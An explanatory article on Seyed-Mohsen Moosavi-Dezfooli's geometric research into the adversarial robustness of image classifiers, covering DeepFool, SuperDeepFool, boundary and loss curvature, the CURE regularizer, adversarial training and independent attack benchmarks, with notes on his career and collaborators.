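# Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's geometric approach to the robustness of neural networks

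## Who Moosavi-Dezfooli is and what his research measures

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli is a machine-learning researcher who studies why tiny changes to an image can make a neural network give a different answer. For example, a network that recognises a whale in a photograph may label it a turtle after a change too small for a viewer to notice. Since 2015 he and his co-authors have treated this as a problem in geometry. An image made of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A classifier, which gives each image one label from a fixed list, divides that space into regions. The regions meet along the decision boundary, where the classifier's top two labels are tied. The classifier's robustness at an image is the distance from that image to the nearest point on the boundary.

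Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in his doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering the weakness. Their search method was too slow for large images, so the failures could still be seen as rare exceptions. Researchers also disagreed about the cause. Some thought networks were too complex, while others thought they were too close to linear. A fast and accurate measure of distance gave researchers a way to compare networks and, later, to test explanations like these.

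### Robustness as a distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, put the definition like this:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

Here x is the image, k̂(x) is the label the classifier gives it, r is a change added to the image number by number, and ‖r‖₂ is the length of that change. A small change that someone has chosen to make a classifier change its answer is an adversarial perturbation. The smallest one that works is the minimal perturbation, and Δ(x) is its length. To get one figure for a whole classifier, they divide by the length of the image itself and average over the data:

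ρ_adv = average over x of Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂

They estimated ρ_adv at 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. On average, a change with about one five-hundredth of the image's norm was enough to change the predicted label.

For example, suppose a linear classifier with two inputs answers "yes" when f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive and "no" when it is negative. The boundary is the straight line where f is zero. The distance to it, Δ, is |f(x)| divided by 5, the length of the weight vector (3, 4). At the point (3, 4), f equals 20, so Δ is 4. The minimal perturbation meets the line at a right angle, at (0.6, 0.8). A deep network's boundary is bent and has thousands of dimensions, and there is no such formula for the distance to it, so researchers estimate Δ with a search.

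Δ measures how hard it is to change the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so it cannot replace accuracy. A useless classifier that called every image a cat would have an infinite Δ, because it has no decision boundary.

A classifier's accuracy does not measure how far images lie from its decision boundary, as a toy example in *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) illustrates. Images in one class show a vertical stripe, and images in the other show a horizontal stripe. The first class is also slightly brighter than the second, by too little for the eye to notice. A linear classifier can get every image right from brightness alone, but its boundary then lies so close to the images that a slight change in overall brightness flips its answer. A classifier that uses the stripe's direction is just as accurate, but its boundary lies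 much farther from the images, and changing its answer requires turning the stripe.

Fawzi and his co-authors suggest that deep networks may likewise depend on some proxy for the things people see. The short distances between images and the decision boundary are consistent with that idea but don't establish it, since a boundary can pass close to an image for other reasons. They call the relation between a network's architecture and its robustness an open problem.

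### Norms, attacks and adversarial training

Distance depends on how length is measured, and this research uses two measures. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 adds a faint haze with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. Switching a single number from 0 to 1 has a norm of 1 on both measures, so it is a smaller change than the haze in ℓ2 but a far larger one in ℓ∞.

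Neither norm models human eyesight. Moosavi-Dezfooli concedes that nobody has a good mathematical definition of "imperceptible", and that using norms in its place makes the definition of an adversarial example somewhat arbitrary. But he can prove theorems about a definition based on norms.

There are also two ways to search for a perturbation. A minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool, looks for the smallest perturbation that fools a model and reports its length for each image. A fixed-budget attack looks for any fooling perturbation no larger than a set size, written ε, so its result for each image is a yes or a no. The standard example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) describes its ℓ∞ form. PGD uses the loss, the number that training reduces and that is high when the network's answer is wrong. At each step, PGD works out whether raising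 or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves the value a little in that direction. It then brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a fixed-budget attack.

Knowing Δ(x) exactly for every test image would be enough to compute robust accuracy for every ε. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose distance to the boundary exceeds ε in the same norm. A single reported value is therefore one point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε. A weak attack of either kind makes a network look more robust than it is, because a successful perturbation proves that the boundary is at most that far away, but a failed search doesn't rule out a boundary within the distance searched. For this reason, much of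 Moosavi-Dezfooli's work goes into the quality of the search.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a model learns to classify perturbed inputs correctly. Geometrically, this pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The best-known method, from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, generates the perturbed inputs with an attack that limits perturbations to a fixed maximum size. Moosavi-Dezfooli's main alternative, curvature regularization, adds a penalty on curvature to the training objective.

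### Two kinds of curvature

The distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary doesn't describe the boundary's shape around that point. Boundary curvature measures how strongly the boundary bends near an input. If you stand a metre from a long flat wall, you reach it after a metre by walking straight at it, take longer at a slant, and never reach it by walking alongside it. In a small round room, you soon reach the wall whichever way you go. Curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the input, as in the round room, and negative where it bends away. The distinction matters most for universal perturbations, single fixed changes that alter a classifier's answer on most images, because a fixed change cannot point directly at the nearest part of the boundary for every image.

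Loss curvature, which is different from boundary curvature, is how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the input changes. Researchers measure it using the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A strongly nonlinear function can still have a flat boundary, and Moosavi-Dezfooli draws examples in his thesis. A simple case is x₁(1 + x₂²), whose graph is curved but which equals zero only along the straight line x₁ = 0. Inferring the shape of the boundary from the curvature of the loss therefore requires an extra step.

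### Career

Moosavi-Dezfooli earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Tehran Polytechnic in 2012 and a master's in communication systems at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2014, according to Imperial College London's *Dr Seyed Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli*. His first listed paper was about locating several smartphones by sound, using matrices of the distances between them.

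He stayed at EPFL for his doctorate, which Pascal Frossard supervised in the Signal Processing Laboratory (LTS4). In *Robustness of classifiers*, a talk at Google in Zurich, Frossard (2017) listed the laboratory's main topics as image and video processing and the processing of signals on graphs, such as traffic or brain networks, so AI security was not its main focus. During the doctorate, Moosavi-Dezfooli did two internships at Apple in California, both with Oncel Tuzel, and visited Stefano Soatto at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He presented his thesis on 11 November 2019.

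From 2019 to 2021 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Machine Learning at ETH Zurich, and then became a lecturer at Imperial College London. He has since moved to Apple. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), a paper on a family of attacks that generalises DeepFool, gives his affiliation as Apple in Zurich, and Khodabandeh and his co-authors still listed him at Apple in May 2025. Imperial's undated profile of him as a lecturer appears to be older, since it lists no publication dated after 2021.

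### Colleagues and students

Moosavi-Dezfooli was a doctoral student in LTS4, Frossard's laboratory, so most of his co-authors on the early papers were colleagues. The most important was Alhussein Fawzi, who worked with him from the start of the doctorate. In his acknowledgements, Moosavi-Dezfooli wonders how much of the thesis would exist without Fawzi's encouragement. Fawzi was at EPFL for the DeepFool paper but had left by 2017, when *Universal adversarial perturbations* listed him at UCLA and another co-author, Omar Fawzi, at ENS Lyon. Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez, also a member of LTS4, led a 2021 review of how adversarial robustness can help researchers understand and improve deep learning, with Moosavi-Dezfooli among the co-authors.

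Apostolos Modas was a labmate and a co-author of that review, and Moosavi-Dezfooli also lists him among the students he supervised at EPFL, for a doctoral project on perturbations that change only a few pixels. The project led to a joint paper, *SparseFool*, in 2019. Moosavi-Dezfooli also supervised Can Kanbak's master's thesis, and the two then published with Frossard on robustness to geometric changes in an image. Yujia Liu, a research intern, worked on fooling a classifier with few queries and without access to its internals, and Melika Behjati worked on universal perturbations for text. Eric Bezzam tried DeepFool on commercial classifiers in a semester project.

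Andreas Floros, a doctoral student from Moosavi-Dezfooli's years at Imperial, names him and Pier Luigi Dragotti as his two supervisors. Floros works on computer vision and diffusion models, which generate images, so his research is not simply a continuation of Moosavi-Dezfooli's work on boundaries.

Other co-authors have also continued that work. Mahed Abroshan was at Imperial when he worked on *SuperDeepFool*. Its first author, Alireza Abdollahpoorrostam, studied at Tehran Polytechnic, as Moosavi-Dezfooli had, and is now a graduate researcher at EPFL with Daniel Kuhn and Frossard. He is reformulating adversarial training using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Mohammadreza Salmani is first author of a 2026 paper with both men on attacks that work without access to a model's internals, when some queries cost the attacker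 more than others.

### Public statements

Moosavi-Dezfooli has spoken to the press, mostly about image recognition. His fullest statement is in *When deep learning mistakes a coffee maker for a cobra* (2017), an interview EPFL published with him and Fawzi. He called it "alarming" that one nearly invisible perturbation could make a network fail on almost all images. He worried most about medical imaging, since in healthcare "having fool-proof technology is essential". He said he and his colleagues had found their perturbation fairly easily, so people with bad intentions could probably find ways to trick such systems too. He wanted closer theoretical study of how networks work, their potential and "the associated risks".

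In the same interview, he argued that a two-year-old has the concept of a cat after seeing five pictures, while a deep-learning system works through a series of clues. This is the same point as the stripe example, and he stated it with more confidence than the evidence of 2017 allowed. Frossard was more cautious. He told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that such systems were "pretty vulnerable" to altered data and that researchers could often give no guarantees for their performance.

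In his thesis, Moosavi-Dezfooli also argues that adversarial perturbations "are not always harmful", because they can be used to explore regions of a high-dimensional space that nobody can draw. Apart from remarks like these on reliability and security, his public record is technical work.

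## Measuring the distance and curvature of decision boundaries

### How DeepFool works

The distance to a linear classifier's decision boundary has an exact formula, and DeepFool applies that formula to a deep network by treating the network as linear for one step at a time. As before, let the sign of f(x) decide the classifier's answer. At the current point xᵢ, the algorithm computes f and its gradient ∇f, the direction in which f rises fastest. Together these give the linear function that best matches f near xᵢ. The algorithm then moves to the nearest point where that linear function is zero:

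xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

Since f is not linear, the true boundary usually lies elsewhere. The algorithm therefore linearizes f again at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen it by 2% at the end, because the steps often approach the boundary without crossing it.

For example, let f(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, so that the boundary is a circle of radius 1, and let the starting point be (2, 0), at distance 1 from the boundary. There f is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the first step has length 3/4 and ends at (1.25, 0). The next two steps end at (1.025, 0) and (1.0003, 0). In exact arithmetic, the point never gets inside the circle. Lengthening the total perturbation from 0.9997 to 1.0197 moves the point to (0.980, 0), inside the circle.

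With more than two classes, the current class has a boundary with each of the others. At every step, DeepFool linearizes the difference between each other class's score and the current class's score, then moves the input to the nearest linearized boundary.

The circle is an easy case because its gradient always points along the line to the nearest boundary point. On a less regular surface, the first step may not point toward the nearest boundary point. Each later step starts where the last one ended and is chosen without regard to the distance from the original image, so the total perturbation can be larger than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors acknowledged that their greedy method is not guaranteed to find the minimal perturbation, but they believed that it came close.

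On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average perturbation's norm was 0.27% of the image's for the network CaffeNet, somewhat more than for GoogLeNet. The fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, needed perturbations about 13 times as long on CaffeNet and 25 times as long on GoogLeNet.

That comparison slightly favours DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the ℓ∞ norm better than ℓ2. Measured in ℓ∞, its perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's on the smaller datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour images in ten classes). DeepFool's advantage over Szegedy's method was mostly speed. On one CIFAR-10 network the two methods found perturbations of nearly equal length, but DeepFool took about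 a second per image and Szegedy's method took more than 50 seconds.

### How well the distances held up

The DeepFool paper warned that inaccurate attacks could lead to misleading conclusions about robustness. Eight years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli helped show that the warning applied to DeepFool too. A minimal perturbation must end on the decision boundary and meet it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested whether DeepFool's perturbations met both conditions.

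For the first condition, they shrank each perturbation and checked whether it still fooled the network. If a perturbation is minimal, any shrinking should make it fail. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, most of DeepFool's perturbations still worked until they were shortened by about a tenth. The deliberate 2% overshoot could explain only a small part of that excess.

The second condition failed more badly. They measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so a perfectly aligned perturbation would score 1. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger network. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees from the normal, so the perturbation is nearly parallel to the boundary.

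SuperDeepFool adds a projection step to correct the direction of DeepFool's perturbation. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, the algorithm computes the normal there and keeps only the part of the perturbation that points along it. This amounts to replacing the nearby boundary with a flat surface and dropping a perpendicular onto it from the original image. If the perturbation was 60 degrees off the normal, the projection halves its length. If the new point is no longer across the boundary, DeepFool runs again from there, and another projection follows.

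Other combinations of the two steps performed worse. Abdollahpoorrostam and his co-authors suspect that several projections in a row undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

The projection raised the average cosine to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the larger network, which is much better but still well short of a right angle. The ImageNet comparison used one ResNet-50 with standard training and one with adversarial training. The other five attacks are minimum-norm attacks by other researchers.

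| Attack | Median ℓ2 distance, standard | Median ℓ2 distance, adversarially trained | Ratio | Gradient computations per image, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 | 4.4 | 23 |
| C&W | 0.21 | 1.17 | 5.6 | 82,667 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1.10 | 6.5 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 100 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 900 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 37 |

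Adversarial training moves the boundary about four times as far away as measured by DeepFool, but about nine times as far as measured by SuperDeepFool. DeepFool overstated the distance for both networks, by a factor of 3.4 for the standard one but only 1.7 for the adversarially trained one. This is probably because DeepFool relies on linear approximations, which work better on the adversarially trained network because it is closer to linear.

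SuperDeepFool's perturbations are usually only slightly shorter than those found by ALMA, FMN and FAB, and its clearer advantage is that it needs far fewer gradient computations. On a robust MNIST model, ALMA found slightly shorter perturbations (a median of 1.26 against 1.37) but used about 20 times as many gradient computations. SuperDeepFool's speed also makes it practical for adversarial training and for speeding up AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

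### Independent rankings and error bounds

Researchers who propose a new attack usually choose the models, settings and competing implementations for the comparison. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that freedom by running 102 implementations of about 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For each image, they recorded the shortest perturbation that any attack found. An attack scores 100% if it matches this minimum on every image, and its score falls as its curve of robust accuracy against ε rises above the curve for these shortest perturbations.

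DeepFool performed poorly on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, scoring 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another, while the two leading attacks, DDN and APGD, each scored 92.9%. Both versions of DeepFool were among the five worst attacks, and it was also among the five worst in ℓ∞. The faster ℓ2 version took only 21 seconds, compared with 278 for DDN, so DeepFool remains a quick way to get a rough figure. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, and Cinà and his co-authors used it to measure distance by searching for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. Its tie for first place suggests that the quality of the optimization matters more than whether an attack was designed to find the smallest perturbation or to succeed within a fixed budget.

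Cinà and colleagues did not test SuperDeepFool, so the evidence for its accuracy comes from its developers. Conflicting results for another attack, DDN, give some reason to want an outside check. On ImageNet, DDN looks weak in the SuperDeepFool comparison, with a median distance of 0.17 where other attacks reach 0.10, yet Cinà's group ranks it first in ℓ2, with 98.6%. The two groups used different code, settings and models. Cinà's group also kept the best perturbation found at any point in a run, while many implementations return only the last one.

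The score is also limited because it compares attacks with the best attack found so far, not with the true distance. Each measured distance is only an upper bound, so the ratio of two measured distances does not bound the true ratio. The true gain from adversarial training on ResNet-50 could therefore be smaller than four-fold or larger than nine-fold.

A perturbation can meet both conditions for a minimal perturbation and still be longer than necessary. For example, if the decision boundary is a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin and the input is at (0.5, 0), the straight paths from the input to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both meet the boundary at right angles, but the first is 0.5 long and the second is 1.5.

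The theorems about these attacks also don't show that alternating DeepFool with projection finds the nearest point on the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and his co-authors prove that DeepFool converges to some point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient neither changes too fast nor gets too small. They also prove that repeated projection converges either to a perturbation in line with the normal or to no perturbation at all.

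They also use a theorem from a 2022 paper by Fabio Brau and colleagues on minimal perturbations with provable estimation error. For any chosen angle, if an input is close enough to the boundary, the gradient at the input lies within that angle of the normal at the nearest boundary point. This justifies following the gradient over short distances. Applying the theorem to a particular network requires knowing how close the input must be, but the theorem as they state it guarantees only that a small enough distance exists.

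### The shape of the boundary

At a boundary point in n-dimensional space, n − 1 independent directions run along the boundary, and the boundary can bend by a different amount in each. The principal curvatures are the amounts of bending in a set of these directions chosen to include the most and least curved ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures.

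In his thesis, Moosavi Dezfooli computed these curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small networks. Nearly all were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions. Where it did bend, it bent away from the image more often than towards it. One of the networks was a LeNet, a type for which DeepFool's perturbations later proved nearly perpendicular to the boundary, so errors in locating the nearest point probably matter less here than they would for a ResNet.

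He also asked whether the region for one label is a single piece or many scattered ones. He took 1,000 pairs of points that CaffeNet gave the same label and, for every pair, found a path between them that seemed to stay inside the region, even when one of the points was random noise or an adversarial image. The paths were almost straight, about 0.01% longer than a straight line. This is strong evidence but not proof, because he checked the paths only at closely spaced points, and a path could leave the region briefly between two of them.

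Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied the same questions with a different method in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that fools the network, then for the shortest one at a right angle to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. They then picked random directions within the space spanned by these 50 and measured the distance to the boundary along each.

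The decision boundary was close to the images in many directions. For the standard network, a perturbation of length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions fooled the network on every image. With adversarial training, the network classified 65% of images correctly at that length along the first direction, and 87% along the tenth. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as the researchers added dimensions, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occur only in small, isolated regions.

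The measurements exclude random directions in which the boundary lies outside the range of valid pixel values. For the standard network, that could be up to 60% of the directions. The boundary may well be farther away in those directions, so the published averages probably somewhat understate its distance.

Paiton and his co-authors used 50 of the images to measure curvature. The usual activation function, ReLU, makes a network piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist and its boundary bends only at creases. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group had dealt with this by comparing gradients at nearby points. Paiton's group instead retrained the networks with smooth activation functions, which had little effect on accuracy.

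They found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, especially in the directions where it lies closest to the image. Training made much more difference than architecture. This supports Moosavi-Dezfooli's link between curvature and vulnerability. But comparing trained networks cannot show that the flattening causes the robustness, because adversarial training may change other things too.

For standard networks, the mean curvature near images was mostly negative, in line with the thesis. Measuring at the boundary point nearest the image could account for part of this. If the boundary curved towards the image more tightly there than a circle centred on the image, another boundary point would be nearer. This limits how positive the curvature at the nearest point can be, but not how negative.

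### The dispute over curvature formulas

Paiton and colleagues agree with much of what Moosavi-Dezfooli found but argue that his formulas for boundary curvature are wrong. The thesis obtains the principal curvatures as eigenvalues of the matrix

PHP / ‖∇F‖₂

Here F is the difference between the scores of the two tied classes, and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. P should remove only the component of a vector along the normal. Ben Poole and colleagues had used the same expression in 2016, with P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ/‖∇F‖₂², where I is the identity matrix. The thesis omits the division and gives P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which removes exactly that component only when the gradient has length 1.

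Paiton and his co-authors tested both versions on spheres of radius r, whose principal curvatures are all 1/r. For radius 1 in ten dimensions, they report an average error of 0.1 for Poole's version and about 150 for the one in the thesis, while their own formula is accurate to many decimal places. They conclude that projecting the Hessian cannot give the right curvature for a decision boundary.

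Working through the test by hand leads to a different conclusion. The test uses F(x) = ‖x‖² to define the sphere, so the gradient is 2x, its length is 2r, and the Hessian is 2I. With Poole's P, the expression simplifies to P/r. Its eigenvalues are 1/r for each of the n − 1 directions along the sphere, which is correct, and 0 for the normal. The 0 is not a curvature, because the normal does not run along the surface. Counting it as one produces an average error of exactly 1/(nr), which matches all nine errors in the published table for Poole's version.

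The thesis's printed P also gives 1/r in every direction along the sphere. Its extra eigenvalue, in the normal direction, is (1 − 4r²)²/r, which is wrong and can be large, but not large enough to explain the published errors. For radius 1, it would produce an average error of 4 in two dimensions, where the table has 24, and 0.8 in ten dimensions, where the table has about 150.

All nine entries fit a different calculation, subtracting the number ‖∇F‖₂² from every entry of the identity matrix. Common numerical software does this if a programmer writes the product of the gradient with itself so that it yields a number instead of a matrix. A coding mistake in the test is therefore a plausible source of the largest errors, though the table alone cannot prove it.

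In deriving its own formula, Paiton's group also shows that the curvature in a direction along the boundary equals the second derivative of F in that direction divided by the length of the gradient, up to sign. The thesis contains the same equation, and Moosavi Dezfooli writes that he used it to compute the principal curvatures. If he did, those numbers are sound even if the printed P is wrong.

The printed formula passes the test on the sphere but can fail on other surfaces, because a P without the division can mix the normal with directions along the boundary. For example, the boundary of F(x, y) = y(3 + x) near the origin is the straight line y = 0. Its curvature is zero, and Poole's version gives zero, but the thesis's printed version gives eigenvalues of about 2.7 and −2.7.

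So it matters which P the original code used, especially for results that rely on P directly, such as the thesis's measurements of how strongly the boundary curves along directions shared by many images. Paiton and his co-authors are also right that the formula changed from paper to paper without a derivation. A 2018 paper on universal perturbations, for example, leaves out the division by the gradient's length. The omission doesn't change the sign of the curvature at any one point, but it gives images with steep gradients more weight in an average. Paiton and his co-authors allow that the earlier papers may have computed the right values for the cases they studied. Their own measurements, made with a separately derived formula, show the same tilt towards negative curvature, so an error in P is unlikely to have produced that finding.

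## Theory and training experiments on curvature and adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary near images, but that doesn't show that flatness makes a network robust. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors studied whether it does, using a theorem and a training experiment, and compared their results with standard adversarial training.

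### Training against a fixed budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ a perturbation, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack, which searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss.

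Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it by repeating one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(θ, xₜ, y) )

The gradient is with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π keeps the total change within ε. During training, PGD starts from a random point near each image, and the network then trains on the resulting image with the correct label.

PGD could get stuck at a perturbation that raises the loss much less than the worst one would. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The end points were far apart but had nearly equal losses, so if a much worse perturbation exists, gradient-based attacks rarely find it. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with ε = 8/255, classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

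This training targets a single budget and may give little protection beyond it. In the same paper, an MNIST network trained with ε = 0.3 lost robust accuracy sharply soon after the attack's ε passed 0.3. The distances found by a minimum-norm attack would reveal such a drop at any ε.

Mądry and his co-authors expected robust boundaries to be more complicated than ordinary ones. Even when a straight line separates two sets of points, separating the squares of radius ε around those points can require a winding boundary. In line with this, their smallest networks failed under PGD training and gave every image the same label. Their expectation can be reconciled with the finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary. They compared robust boundaries with the simplest boundary that separates the data, while Paiton's group compared them with the boundaries that standard training produces.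 A boundary can also wind between images and still be nearly flat close to each one.

### How loss curvature limits the distance

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first fine-tuned a standard ResNet-18 on adversarial examples generated with DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, this greatly reduced the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss.

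Their attack results also suggest that fine-tuning made the loss more linear. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. If the loss were linear within that budget, one step would find the maximum and the two accuracies would match. After fine-tuning, they nearly matched, at 61.0% and 56.9%.

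The theorem covers a classifier with two classes that labels an image correctly as long as the loss stays below a threshold t. It assumes that the loss near the image is a quadratic function. The minimal perturbation r* then satisfies

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

where g is the gradient of the loss at the image, ν is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian (taken to be positive), and c = t − ℓ(x) is how far the loss ℓ must rise before the label changes.

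In the proof, a perturbation of length a raises the loss by at most ‖g‖a + νa²/2, and it reaches this limit when it points along both the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature. Changing the label requires raising the loss by at least c, so solving ‖g‖a + νa²/2 = c for a gives the bound.

For example, if ‖g‖ = c = 1, the bound approaches 1 as ν approaches 0, and is 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. With the same starting point and slope, the guaranteed distance at ν = 12 is therefore only a third of what it is when the loss is almost linear.

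Moving only in the direction of greatest curvature also gives an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation. This equals the lower bound when the gradient points in that direction. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 on the original CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after fine-tuning. In the example with ν = 4, the minimal perturbation lies between 0.50 and 0.61 for a cosine of 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 for a cosine of 0.90.

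These bounds depend on a local quadratic approximation of the loss, which may be accurate at the image but inaccurate at the boundary. The theorem includes no term for that error.

The theorem also concerns the curvature of the loss, not of the boundary. In the fine-tuned network, the loss curves most in nearly the same direction as its gradient, which points roughly towards the boundary, whereas boundary curvature concerns directions along the boundary. So ν mostly measures how the loss steepens towards the boundary and gives little information about how the boundary bends.

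Lower curvature raises the bound only if g and c stay the same. With no curvature, the distance is c/‖g‖, which can still be tiny if the gradient is large. For example, the classifier that tells stripes apart by brightness has a flat boundary that is very close to the images. Adversarial training changes the gradient as well as the curvature. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a network on SuperDeepFool's examples, the average norm of the Hessian was 0.73, compared with 600 for a standard network, and the average norm of the gradient was 0.38, compared with 9.54.

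### Lowering curvature without adversarial examples

Low curvature could be the reason adversarial training works, or a side effect of it. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lowered the curvature directly, without training on perturbed images. Their method, curvature regularization or CURE, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

γ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is a vector of length 1 made from the signs of the gradient, h is the distance between the two points compared, and γ is the weight of the penalty. If the loss were linear between the two points, their gradients would be equal and the penalty would be zero. Penalizing curvature in every direction would be too slow, so the method penalizes it only along z, where it is usually high. The estimated curvature over all directions also fell.

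CURE compares gradients along the direction in which the fast gradient sign method perturbs images, and networks trained with CURE became robust. But when Mądry's group trained networks on that method's examples with a large ε, the networks had no robustness to PGD, because they had learned to handle only a narrow set of perturbed images.

The CIFAR-10 results below are for 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255.

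| Network and measure | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, accuracy on unperturbed images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet, accuracy on unperturbed images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

In the paper's abstract, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors call CURE's robustness "on par" with that of adversarial training, but in the main text they call the results "slightly worse". The second description is more accurate, though "slightly" understates the gap for ResNet-18, which is 7.4 percentage points. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CURE reached 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. They suggest that the gap comes from effects that a quadratic approximation misses, or from poorly chosen settings for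 γ and h.

But CURE took less computation than adversarial training. Its penalty takes 2 backward passes through the network, compared with about 10 for a strong attack, and CURE needed only 20 epochs of fine-tuning after standard training.

A penalty on curvature alone produced 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 90% on WideResNet. This is a much stronger test of causation than comparing networks after adversarial training. But the penalty also falls if all the gradients shrink, and the paper tracks curvature and robust accuracy during training but not the size of the gradient, ‖g‖. Some of the gain may therefore come from smaller gradients.

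A more serious worry is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker even though the decision boundary is still close. For instance, a network that is extremely confident near an image has gradients close to zero there. CURE's penalty would then also be close to zero, and PGD would have almost no gradient to follow.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors checked for gradient masking. Running PGD for 40 or 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also tried SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients. If masking had protected the network, SPSA should have fooled it more often than PGD did, but robust accuracy was higher under SPSA, at 44.5%. These checks were sensible, though the researchers chose the attacks on their own defence.

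### Independent tests of CURE

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack so that robustness evaluations would no longer depend on how well researchers tune their attacks. It combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these two uses a loss that stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four fools the network.

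They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. CURE's WideResNet fell from 41.4% to 38.5% and its ResNet-18 from 36.3% to 33.7%. Mądry's network, which used standard adversarial training, fell by about the same amount, from 47.0% to 44.0%, while several other defences lost between 23 and 40 points. CURE's small drops are better evidence against gradient masking than the original checks.

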